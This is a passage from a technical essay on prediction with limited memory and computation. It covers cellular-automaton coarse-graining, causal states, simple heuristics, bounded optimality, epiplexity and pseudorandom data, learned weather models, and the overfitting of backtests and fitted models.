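In rule 105, a cell turns black if an even number of three cells (itself and its two neighbours) are black. After two steps, a cell is black if an odd number of three cells (itself and the cells two places to its left and right) were black at the start. Suppose we group the cells into pairs and record only whether the two cells in each pair are the same or different. Two steps later, a pair is "different" exactly when an odd number of three pairs (itself and its two neighbours) were "different". This summary needs half as many bits, and one update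 of a pair replaces four updates of cells, two for each cell.

*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* gives this kind of coarse-graining as a reason why imperfect models can predict better than chance. The coarse-graining may also be inexact, so that most but not all of the detailed states follow the simple rule. Suppose each cell under rule 105 has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. The forecast for a pair then fails if an odd number of four particular cells flip, which happens 3.9% of the time. The expected log loss is 0.24 bits, compared with 1 bit for a guess.

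Manfred wanted an agent with a simplified model of a complicated situation to still believe, in some sense, in the laws of physics. Exact coarse-grainings meet this requirement, since the rule for pairs follows from rule 105, so an agent can use it and still believe rule 105.

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of information that a summary can leave out: details that have no effect on the automaton's long-run behaviour, and details that affect the future of individual cells but not the future of the summary. In rule 110, for example, merging the 4,096 possible blocks of 12 cells into 2,965 classes loses only details of the first kind, but it saves less than half a bit out of 12. Saving more usually requires discarding details of the second kind.

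Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, illustrates this. A black cell is a car, which moves right if the next cell is empty. If we keep only the number of cars in each pair of cells, these counts follow an exact rule with three states: zero, one or two cars. The counts show where the traffic jams are, but not which cell of a pair a single car occupies.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. They suspect they missed the other 16 only because their computing power was limited. The 240 include rules whose detailed behaviour looks random, and rule 110, which can carry out any computation. Such a rule is called computationally irreducible, because no general method can find its state after a million steps much faster than running all of them. Stephen Wolfram had suggested that irreducibility explains why people find complex systems so hard to model. Israeli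 and Goldenfeld replied that irreducibility is a problem only for someone who wants every detail.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's strongest example is weaker than it sounds, because an exact summary can contain almost no information. The predictable summary of rule 110 marks the blocks that read 01010, a pattern the rule never produces, so the forecast after the first step is always "none". They acknowledge that this is trivial in their first report on the work, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They had no richer example among the 256 rules whose irreducibility anyone had proved, although they showed how to build one artificially by running rule 110 alongside a simple rule.

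Finding a good summary can also take a lot of computation. There are 65,534 ways to sort blocks of four cells into two classes, excluding the two that put every block in the same class. For blocks of five cells, there are more than 4 billion. An agent that has to search for its own coarse-graining may use more computation on the search than the summary ever saves.

### The smallest summary that loses nothing

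*Computational Mechanics* (2001), by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield, describes the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as complete records do. The paper puts two histories in the same class, called a causal state, if the probabilities of all possible futures are the same after either one. An agent then needs to remember only the current causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that any other summary that predicts as well must distinguish all the causal states, so none can be smaller.

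Suppose a source repeatedly tosses a fair coin and prints 0 for heads and 11 for tails. Every completed run of 1s has an even length, so to predict the next symbol, an agent only has to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. If it is odd, the next symbol must be a 1. If it is even, 0 and 1 are equally likely. The agent can therefore store this one bit and discard the rest of the history without predicting any worse.

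The summary is sometimes larger. For a coin of unknown bias, the causal state is the number of 0s and 1s so far, so it takes a new value with every toss. But the order of the tosses doesn't matter, so a million tosses can be summarized in at most about 40 bits instead of a million.

Causal states show which information an agent can safely forget, but finding them requires knowing the true probabilities of the future or estimating those probabilities well. Causal states also preserve everything that helps predict any part of the data. An agent that cares about only one part may be able to discard much more, as in the traffic example.

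### How much accuracy a discarded bit costs

Manfred concluded that when an agent discards information that matters, the number of bits discarded is too poor a guide to the loss of accuracy, and that the agent has to learn from experience how well each model works. Manfred's first idea for judging models that sort data into bins was to calculate the loss of accuracy from that number. This would work if forecasts changed only slightly when the data became slightly coarser. Hurricane forecasts can change much more, because a small difference in the initial conditions can send a storm along a very different route.

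The doubling map is a standard example of chaos. Its state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the state and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. The first digit is 0 if the state is in the left half of the interval and 1 if it is in the right half.

Suppose an agent knows the first 20 binary digits of the state, which gives its value to within about one part in a million. The agent can tell with certainty which half the state is in now and after each of the next 19 steps. After 20 steps it has used up all its digits, and its forecast is no better than a coin toss. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten steps.

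How useful a digit is depends on what the agent is predicting. If the agent forgets the 20th digit, it can no longer predict which half the state will be in after 19 steps, but its forecasts for earlier steps are unaffected. It doesn't need any digits to predict what share of a long period the state will spend in each half. For a starting point chosen at random, that share approaches 50% with probability 1 as the number of steps grows, and over 10,000 steps it lies between 49% and 51% with a probability of about 95%. There are exceptions. A state that starts at 1/7 moves to 2/7, then 4/7 and back to 1/7, so it spends two thirds of its time in the left half. The probability of choosing any such starting point at random is zero.

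How much a digit helps prediction also depends on the system. Suppose an agent keeps only the first digit of the state and wants to predict which half of the interval the state will be in after one step. Under the doubling map, its expected log loss is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If each step instead adds 0.001 to the state, the state changes halves only once in 500 steps, and the expected log loss is 0.02 bits.

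Suwandi gives an exact formula for the loss. Suppose a predictor sees only a summary of the history, such as the last few symbols. Its lowest possible excess log loss over a predictor with the full history is

the sum over all steps of I(next symbol; full history | summary)

The conditional mutual information I measures how much the full history would lower the expected log loss on the next symbol for a predictor that already has the summary. It can't be negative, by the data-processing inequality, and it is zero at every step if the summary contains the causal state. If the predictor also uses the summary imperfectly, that error adds further loss.

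In Suwandi's example, the first symbol is a fair coin toss and the second repeats it. A predictor that discards the first symbol loses one bit on the second, and training can't remove this loss. For the source that prints 0 for heads and 11 for tails, a predictor that stores the last ten symbols makes worse forecasts than one that stores only whether the current run of 1s is odd or even, despite using ten times as much memory. If all ten symbols are 1s, they don't show whether the run is odd or even. This happens once in 32 steps on average and loses 0.25 bits each time, or about 0.008 bits per symbol overall. The one-bit summary avoids this loss.

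The formula has two practical limits. Calculating I requires the forecasts from the full history, which a limited agent usually can't compute. The result also applies only to the kinds of history that occur in training, so a detail that made no difference there could matter elsewhere, and an agent that has discarded it can't recover it. *Solomonoff induction without perfect memory* considers an agent whose only evidence is what its memory currently contains, so it has to infer its past as well as its future.

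### Ignoring cues

Forecasters often get better results with fewer cues. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton collected evidence of such "less-is-more" effects in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). One comparison averages results over 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. The task was to decide which of two objects scores higher on some measure, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate.

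The comparison included two simple strategies and multiple regression, which estimates a separate weight for every cue. "Take-the-best" checks the cues in order of reliability and uses only the first one that differs between the two objects. "Tallying" counts the cues in favour of each object, giving them all equal weight.

| Strategy | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
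|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |

Regression overfits, matching past data best but predicting new data worst. Take-the-best does three percentage points better than regression on new data, although it looks up less than a third of the cues.

Gigerenzer and Brighton also describe a study of how companies identify customers who are likely to buy again. Experienced managers treat a customer who has bought nothing for a certain number of months as inactive. This simple rule classified 83% of a clothing retailer's customers correctly, compared with 75% for a standard statistical model that also used the frequency of past purchases. The rule was also more accurate for an airline (77% against 74%), and the two methods tied at 77% for an online music shop.

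These results show that the simple strategies beat particular rivals, but other ways of using all the cues might do better. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love tested this possibility in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018). They built families of Bayesian models in which a single number sets the strength of the prior. With no prior, the model is ordinary regression. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, the model comes to make the same decisions as tallying in one family and take-the-best in another. In all their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions. Parpart and colleagues concluded that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it.

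Suppose a cue has a true effect of 1, and an agent's estimate of that effect is correct on average but has a variance of 2. If the agent multiplies its estimate by a factor w, the expected squared error is (1 − w)² + 2w². Ignoring the cue (w = 0) gives an error of 1, which is better than the error of 2 from using the estimate at full strength (w = 1). The best choice is w = 1/3, which reduces the error to about 0.67.

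To find the best w, the agent needs some idea of how large the effect is compared with the noise in its estimate. A prior supplies this, but a bad prior can do more harm than leaving the cue out. Parpart and colleagues also don't account for the amount of computation required. Their models have to read every cue and compute its weight, whereas take-the-best usually stops after two or three cues.

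## Trading accuracy against the cost of computing

A score that counts only correct answers leaves out the work saved by a strategy like take-the-best. An agent that uses money, energy or time to compute needs a score that includes both accuracy and the resources used.

Suppose a coarse model lowers the log loss of a forecast by 0.30 bits, compared with guessing, and costs 1 unit of computing. A fine model lowers it by 0.45 bits and costs 40 units. If each bit is worth v units to the agent, the net value of a model is

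v × (bits saved) − (cost of computing)

| Value of one bit | Net value of coarse model | Net value of fine model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | −38.65 |
| 100 | 29 | 5 |
| 260 | 77 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 299 | 410 |

When a bit is worth 100 units, the fine model is better than guessing but worse than the coarse model, because its computation uses 39 more units to gain 0.15 bits, which are worth only 15. The fine model is the better choice only if a bit is worth more than 39/0.15 = 260 units. On a computer where the same computation uses a tenth as many units, this threshold falls to 26, so the best model depends on the computer.

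The speed priors discussed earlier also charge for time, but at a fixed rate, whatever the agent stands to gain from the forecast.

### When a computation is worth running

Lower log loss has no practical value if it doesn't change what the agent does. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. The value of a computation is the expected payoff of the action the agent would choose after computing, minus that of the action it would choose now, minus the payoff lost by computing. Good's theorem covers the case in which that loss is zero.

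Suppose an agent earns 1,000 units for correctly guessing whether the next symbol is 0 or 1, and its coarse model puts the probability of 0 at 60%. The agent can guess 0 now and expect 600 units, or first spend 40 units to run the fine model. If the fine model is equally likely to raise the probability to 90% or lower it to 30%, the agent would guess 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Its expected payoff would then be the average of 900 and 700, which is 800. That is 200 more than guessing now, so the computation has a net value of 160 after subtracting the 40 units spent.

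If the coarse model instead gives a 0 a probability of 95%, and the fine model would only change this to 99% or 91%, the agent guesses 0 either way. The fine forecast has a lower expected log loss, but here it is worth no more than the weak hint in the previous section, so running the fine model would waste 40 units. A sensible agent therefore runs the coarse model first and runs the fine one only when it could change the decision.

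To calculate these values, though, the agent has to estimate what the fine model might return, and making that estimate also takes computing. Deciding whether the estimate is worth making raises the same problem again, and so on without end.

Russell and Wefald stopped the regress by using estimates of the value of computation that take little computing to make. For example, an agent can keep a table of how often the fine model has changed its guess at each level of confidence, and looking up an entry takes almost no computing. They also simplified the problem by valuing each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This can lead an agent to stop too early. Suppose each of two computations lowers the payoff by 40 units, and the agent gains 200 only if it runs both. Each has a value of −40 by itself, so the agent runs neither and misses a net gain of 120.

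### Judging the program instead of each act

Russell and Devika Subramanian offered a more general answer in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They start with a machine, a class of environments and a way to score performance. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that fits on the machine has a higher expected score in those environments. The score reflects any time the program spends deciding how long to think, so nobody has to justify those decisions separately.

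For example, suppose 100 forecasts are due every hour and the machine can do 1,000 units of computing in that time. The fine model gives the best forecast in every case, but the machine has time to run it only 25 times, which saves 11.25 bits. Running the coarse model for all 100 forecasts saves 30 bits. A program that uses the fine model for 23 forecasts and the coarse one for the other 77 needs 997 units and saves 33.45 bits. It saves even more if it can identify the 23 forecasts that would gain most from the fine model. The agent doesn't need to decide how many bits a unit of computing is worth, because the time limit forces the choice.

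Russell and Subramanian showed how to find the best program efficiently for one class of agent designs. Because the best program is hard to find in general and can depend on small details of the machine, they also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine.

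A program that isn't given its deadline in advance can use a doubling scheme to perform nearly as well as one that is. It runs a method designed to take one second, then starts again with one designed for two seconds, then four, and so on. At worst, the deadline arrives just before a run finishes. The last completed run then took slightly more than a quarter of the total time, so a machine four times faster makes up for not having the deadline in advance.

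Bounded optimality leaves the search for a good program to the designer, and that search may take a great deal of computation. The designer also has to specify which environments the agent is likely to meet. This again means choosing a prior, but the designer has to do it only once, before the agent starts work.

### A two-part code with a time limit

Bounded optimality ranks whole agents. To measure what a limited predictor can learn from data, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, added a time limit to the two-part code of MDL. They consider only programs that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any possible data set and also generate random samples. For a random source of data X, they choose the program P that minimises

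(length of P) + (expected log loss of P on X)

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, a name formed from "epistemic complexity". It measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of the data that looks random to the observer.

Of the two models in the section on MDL, one is 500 bits long with errors on 10% of symbols, and the other is 5,000 bits long with errors on 9%. If these are the only candidates and the longer one is too slow for the observer to run, a million symbols have an epiplexity of 500 bits and a time-bounded entropy of about 469,000 bits. If the observer gets enough time to run the longer model, epiplexity rises to 5,000 bits and entropy falls to about 436,500 bits, because some of what looked like noise under the shorter model is structure that the longer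 one captures.

Allowing more computing time can never increase the sum of epiplexity and entropy, because every program that was fast enough before is still available. For a million coin tosses, the extra time makes no difference. The best model is always "fair coin", so epiplexity stays at a few bits and entropy at about a million. A strictly alternating sequence has little epiplexity and little entropy.

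### Data that look random to any fast predictor

Data with a very simple origin can still look like coin tosses to any fast predictor. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer output that no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. Any such test's advantage over guessing must shrink faster than one over any power of the seed's length. The software library Jax, for example, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the secret key.

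Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. An agent with unlimited computation could try every seed, discard those that don't match the output so far, and soon predict the rest perfectly. Solomonoff's mixture would lose at most 256 bits in total, plus the length of the generator's program. But a computer that tested 10^18 seeds a second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to try them all. A fast predictor without the seed loses about one bit on every symbol, even if it has the generator's code.

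Finzi and colleagues proved that n bits of pseudorandom output have a time-bounded entropy of more than n − 2 − nε for polynomial-time observers, where ε is the largest advantage that a fast test can have in telling the output from true coin tosses. If a fast model had a log loss well below n bits on the generator's outputs, it could be used as such a test, by answering "generated" whenever the loss on a string is low. The test would rarely give that answer for coin tosses, because fewer than one in 2^c sequences of n tosses can have a log loss more than c bits below n. It would therefore be both fast and reliable, but by definition no fast test can reliably distinguish a pseudorandom generator's outputs from coin tosses.

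Epiplexity must then be small. A two-part code that uses the model "fair coin" encodes the output in n bits plus a constant, so the best two-part code can't be longer. The entropy takes up almost all of this total, leaving at most a constant plus nε bits for the program.

The proof assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which they do if and only if one-way functions exist. A function is one-way if it can be computed quickly, but no fast algorithm given its output for a random input has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. Work by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass, covered in Quanta Magazine, shows that they exist if and only if a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string quickly, is hard to compute for typical strings. If a fast algorithm could find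 this length for almost any string, pseudorandom generators could not exist.

### Does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matter here?

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a well-known assumption about hard problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. According to the hypothesis, the time needed grows exponentially with n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

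2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but in a polynomial-time algorithm it would grow only in proportion to log n. One-way functions can still exist, because they require only that no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse them. Brunner and colleagues also show that many results based on the hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form if one assumes the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict.

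The refutation also removes little of the evidence for one-way functions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about the hardest cases of 3-SAT, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to reverse on random inputs. Nobody had derived hardness on random inputs from hardness in the worst case alone. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* gives additional conditions under which the hypothesis would have implied a form of one-way function, but with the hypothesis refuted, that result no longer supports the existence of such functions.

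The new algorithms are also far too slow to use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves one of them and calculates how large a formula must be before it counts solutions faster than the best existing methods. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, the threshold is about 2^420 conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

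A particular function thought to be one-way may still turn out not to be. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm, published by Anthropic in November, for some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards. It beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than those in use, and Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream systems of this type with ordinary computers. The theorem about pseudorandom output requires only that some one-way function exists, so breaking a single encryption scheme would not overturn it.

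### Noise and structure from simple rules

Nobody can search through all fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method measures how much the loss falls during training. They didn't count the bits needed to store a network's weights, because that count can greatly overstate what the network has learned.

One way to estimate the information in a trained network is to count the bits needed to send its training data to someone who has an identical untrained network. Each symbol takes as many bits as the network's current log loss, and the sender and receiver then both train their networks on that symbol, so the receiver ends up with the data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits that the data would take under the trained network gives the estimate, which is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. If the loss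 falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.6 bits per symbol over a million symbols and then stays there, the estimate is 200,000 bits.

Finzi and colleagues call this method heuristic. They also used a more rigorous one, in which one network learns from samples produced by another. The rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives estimates several times lower, but the two methods rank data sets similarly.

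They tested the idea on cellular automata like those in the previous section. A network received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict what the row would be 48 steps later. Each data set contained 100 million tokens, the units in which the network reads data.

| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly to the optimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | High | Low |
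| 54 | Falls slowly throughout | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite colour of its left neighbour. Every second step restores the original colours, so after 48 steps the pattern has only moved 48 places to the right. Rule 30 mixes the cells so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in complicated ways, and the networks gradually learned some of them.

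But anyone who knows rule 30 can compute the final row with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. By the formal definition, all three data sets therefore have low entropy and low epiplexity at any time limit that allows this simulation. The experiment measured what networks can learn when they have to predict the final row directly, rather than step by step.

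Rule 30 is harder to run backwards than forwards. When Finzi and colleagues trained networks on eight steps of the rule, the networks reached the best possible loss in the forward direction but not in reverse. The total information in two pieces of data can depend on their order for an agent with limited computation, though not for one with unlimited computation. In records of chess games, networks found it harder to predict the moves from the final board than the board from the moves. Networks trained on the harder order also learned more, and were later better at judging which side was ahead.

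### Working out hidden causes

A predictor may also have to do work that the source of the data never did. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells but hid the first h cells of the starting row from the network. The network therefore had to infer what the hidden cells might have been, while generating the data only required applying the rule.

With three hidden cells, eight starting rows are possible. The best strategy is to run all eight forward and, at each new cell of the result, discard the rows that disagree with it. The final loss should then be three bits, the information needed to identify one of eight equally likely rows. With h hidden cells, the networks reached a loss of h bits, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as expected if each hidden cell doubles the number of rows to check. Epiplexity also rose with h, as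 long as h was small enough for the networks to learn the task. A pseudorandom generator is the extreme case, in which the whole seed is hidden and there are far too many candidates to try.

A model can sometimes infer missing information with less computation. In a third experiment, the networks received sequences of 512 symbols and part of the table of probabilities used to generate them. They learned to use the entries they received and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence, although the program that generated the data contained no method of estimation. Epiplexity was higher when only part of the table was missing than when the networks received all of it or none, because they had to learn both methods.

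### When the best model is longer than the true rule

Conway's Game of Life shows how a lack of time can make a longer model preferable. Each cell in a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These two sentences are a complete and exact model, but forecasting a distant state with it means updating the whole grid at every step.

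An observer without time to run the exact rule can learn how common patterns behave. A two-by-two block stays as it is. A glider, a pattern of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. One division is therefore enough to find where a glider in empty space will be after four million steps, whereas the exact rule requires four million rounds of updates. But the observer also has to learn what happens when a glider hits a block or another glider, which depends on their positions and timing. The list of patterns and collisions soon grows much longer than the rule. It is also less reliable, because an unfamiliar collision can make the forecast wrong.

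Finzi and colleagues suggest that the list an observer needs keeps growing with the size of the grid, although they haven't proved it for the Game of Life. They found evidence of the same effect in rule 54. One type of network predicted the final row directly, while another could work through the intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct type did better, and its epiplexity grew as it learned more patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step type suddenly did better, and epiplexity and the total description length dropped sharply. The step-by-step network had probably learned the short rule and had enough computation to apply it.

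Solomonoff's prior gives the exact rule far more weight than a long list of patterns. This is right for an agent with unlimited computation, but it doesn't help an agent that can't finish running that rule. An agent that prefers short programs should therefore compare only programs it has time to run.

A limited agent may also not know the rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies this idea to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from them even though the simulator is deterministic. If the learner receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can fall sharply, because the learner no longer has to discover the rule. But the code helps with forecasting only if the learner has enough computation to run it.

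Most natural data contain far more noise than structure by this measure. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images with the same computing budget, and epiplexity was a tiny share of the total information in all three. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, with over 99% of the information in the images looking random. The theory does not yet explain the larger amounts of structure found in natural data. Even assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues could prove only that some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

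### Learned weather models

Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between simulating a system and learning its patterns. Traditional models divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the equations of physics to advance it in steps of a few minutes. Learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, and they typically advance the forecast 6 or 12 hours per step.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physical model in February 2025. It reported that AIFS outperformed the physical model by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. An AIFS forecast also used about a thousandth as much energy.

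GenCast, a model that Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature*, produces a range of possible forecasts. In tests on the weather of 2019, it beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time. It produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one specialised chip, whereas the physical ensemble takes hours on a supercomputer. In June 2025, Google DeepMind reported that a newer model for cyclones predicted their positions five days ahead with an average error 140 km smaller than the ensemble's. Its five-day forecasts were about as accurate as the ensemble's three-and-a-half-day forecasts.

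In the example at the start of this section, the fine model was more accurate but needed more computing. Here the learned models are often more accurate and need less computing to produce a forecast, so in those cases there is no trade-off at the time of the forecast. Much of the computing happens before then. Training GenCast took roughly five days on 32 chips, as much computing as about 29,000 of its forecasts. A centre that issued 50 forecasts twice a day would use the same amount on forecasts in under ten months. The learned models also depend on physical simulation for their training data, which combine past observations with a physical model, and usually for the starting state of each forecast.

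Physical models can still be better in unusual conditions. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's physical model with several leading learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physical model was more accurate, and the further the weather exceeded the old record, the more the learned models underestimated it. A network has no examples of unprecedented weather to learn from, while the equations of physics still apply to it. Accurate warnings matter most in such weather, so a forecasting centre may have good reason to keep paying for the physical model even if a learned one is better on most days.

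## Why fit to past data overstates accuracy, and the corrections

The weather of 2019 was a clean test of GenCast because the model's training data ended in 2018. Agents often lack such a test. As Manfred pointed out, nobody has access to the future, so an agent has to grade its models by how well they retrodict the data so far.

This grade is fair if someone fixed the model before looking at the data, but biased if they used the same data to build or choose it, because part of the fit then comes from accidents that won't recur. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* remarks that, oddly, a simple model known to be wrong can be a better choice than a complicated one that has got everything right so far. This can happen because the data mix what we want to model with what we want to ignore, and a flexible model fits both.

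### Choosing the best score also selects for luck

Suppose the market moves like a fair coin and someone tests 1,000 worthless rules for predicting its direction on 250 days, about a year of trading. Each rule is right on 125 days on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 days. If the rules are independent, the luckiest should be right on about 151 days, or 60%. Over the next 250 days, that rule will be right about half the time.

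A single rule picked in advance would have only about one chance in 1,000 of scoring 60% or more by luck. A score of 60% is therefore strong evidence of skill if the rule was picked in advance, but no evidence if the rule was selected as the best of 1,000.

| Worthless rules tried | Expected best score, 250 days | Expected best score, 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 51.5% |
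| 1,000 | 60.3% | 53.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 65.4% | 54.9% |

Overfitting is the same effect in a model with adjustable parameters. Each setting of the parameters is a separate rule, and fitting picks the rule that scored best on past data.

Choosing by past score still helps if the rules differ in true accuracy, but the winner's score still tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose the rules' true accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. After 250 days, the best-scoring of 1,000 rules has an expected score of about 60.8% and an expected true accuracy of 51%. After 2,500 days the figures are 54.6% and 52.3%, so a longer record improves the choice and narrows the gap between score and true accuracy.

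### Backtests of trading strategies

Investment firms run backtests, which simulate the profits a strategy would have made on past prices. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how many strategies a researcher can test before a worthless one is likely to look good. It measures performance by the annual Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a risk-free asset divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns.

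With y years of data, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The expected best of N independent strategies is then below

√(2 ln N / y)

A more exact formula gives 1.57 for ten strategies and one year of data. To keep the expected best at or below 1, a researcher with two years of data should try no more than seven strategies, and one with five years no more than 45. By the same formula, trying 1,000 strategies requires almost 11 years of data. Even a simple strategy can overfit. Seven on-off settings give 128 versions, and the expected best of those on one year of data is 2.6.

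Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 1,000 daily prices generated as a random walk. They tried 8,800 monthly trading rules, which differed in the entry day, the holding period, the loss that triggered an exit, and whether they bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule was to buy on the 11th business day of the month and hold for four days. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test designed for a single strategy gave a probability of less than 1% that the true ratio was below zero. The rule had no value, because the prices contained no monthly pattern.

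An overfitted strategy can also do worse than one picked at random. If prices tend to return to a long-run level, a strategy that profited from a chance departure from that level will tend to lose when they return. In simulations of such a process, the strategies that did best in the first half of the record did worst in the second half.

Bailey and colleagues compare leaving trials unreported to an old swindle. A manager emails 102,400 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. The manager repeats this each month with only those who received the correct forecast. After ten months, 100 people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. A researcher who tries many strategies and publishes only the best one misleads investors in the same way, perhaps without meaning to. Nobody can assess the risk of overfitting in a backtest without knowing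 how many strategies the researcher tried, and researchers almost never report this number.

### A bound that counts the models

If the list of possible models is fixed in advance, we can bound the bias no matter how the agent searches the list. For any one model on the list and n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of the model's error rate on the examples being more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²).

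To cover every model at once, we choose a total failure probability δ and give each model h a share of it, δ·2^−|h|, where |h| is the length of the model's description in bits. The shares add up to at most δ if no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a model's share and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

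true error rate ≤ error rate on the data + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.06 for a 100-bit model and 0.19 for a 1,000-bit one. The term is 0.14 for the best of the 1,000 coin-flip rules, each of which takes 10 bits to specify. The best rule's past error rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate of up to 54%, so the bound gives no reason to think the rule has any skill.

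For the 12,600-day stock record, a rule that is right on 55% of days is guaranteed to beat a coin only if its description takes at most 86 bits. The two-part code, which also penalizes a model for its length, gives a similar limit of 91 bits.

The bound requires independent examples from the same source as the cases the agent will face later, and a way of describing models that nobody adjusted after seeing the data. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* discusses a guarantee of this type, known as probably approximately correct learning. The essay notes that the agent gets close to the best model on its list even if none of the models is true, but that the theory assumes randomly sampled data, whereas an agent observes a time series, in which one day's weather or prices may depend on the day before.

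For large models the bound is usually uninformative. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights takes up to 16 million bits to describe. With 10,000 examples, the added term would be about 23.5, but an error rate can't exceed 1. A commenter on Manfred's essay complained that bounds for model classes rich enough to represent any function are always terrible and don't reflect how well such models perform. The bound allows for the unluckiest case, so a network may forecast well even when its bound is uninformative.

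### Akaike's criterion

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate the average bias instead of bounding the worst case. Suppose an engineer chooses the values of k parameters that give the lowest log loss on n observations. On average, the fitted values have a loss on those observations about 0.72k bits below that of the best possible values, because they also fit chance patterns in the sample. Those patterns move the fitted values away from the best ones, so their loss on n new observations is on average about 0.72k bits higher than that of the best values. To correct for the total gap of 1.44k bits, Akaike's criterion adds 1.44 bits per parameter to the past log loss and selects the model with the lowest total.

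This correction is large for the ten-cue forecaster from the section on discarding information, which has 1,024 estimated probabilities. If the engineer fits these probabilities to the whole record, the model appears more than 800 bits better than "fair coin", although only 91 of those bits come from the useful cue. Akaike's criterion adds a penalty of about 1,480 bits, which makes the model more than 600 bits worse than "fair coin". The model that uses only the useful cue has two parameters, so its penalty is about 3 bits and it stays about 90 bits ahead.

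The derivation assumes that the data include many observations per parameter, that the best version of the model is close to the truth, and that new data come from the same process as the old. *Model Selection*, an introduction to the subject, mentions a version of the criterion for small samples.

The criterion also counts only the parameters of each model, not the number of models tried. Bailey and colleagues give the example of a researcher who uses the criterion in a test with a 5% false-positive rate. After 20 attempts, the researcher should expect one worthless model to pass.

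### Held-out data and cross-validation

A more direct method is to set some data aside, build the model from the rest, and test it once on the data set aside. The added term then doesn't depend on the model's length. With 2,500 independent test examples and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.024.

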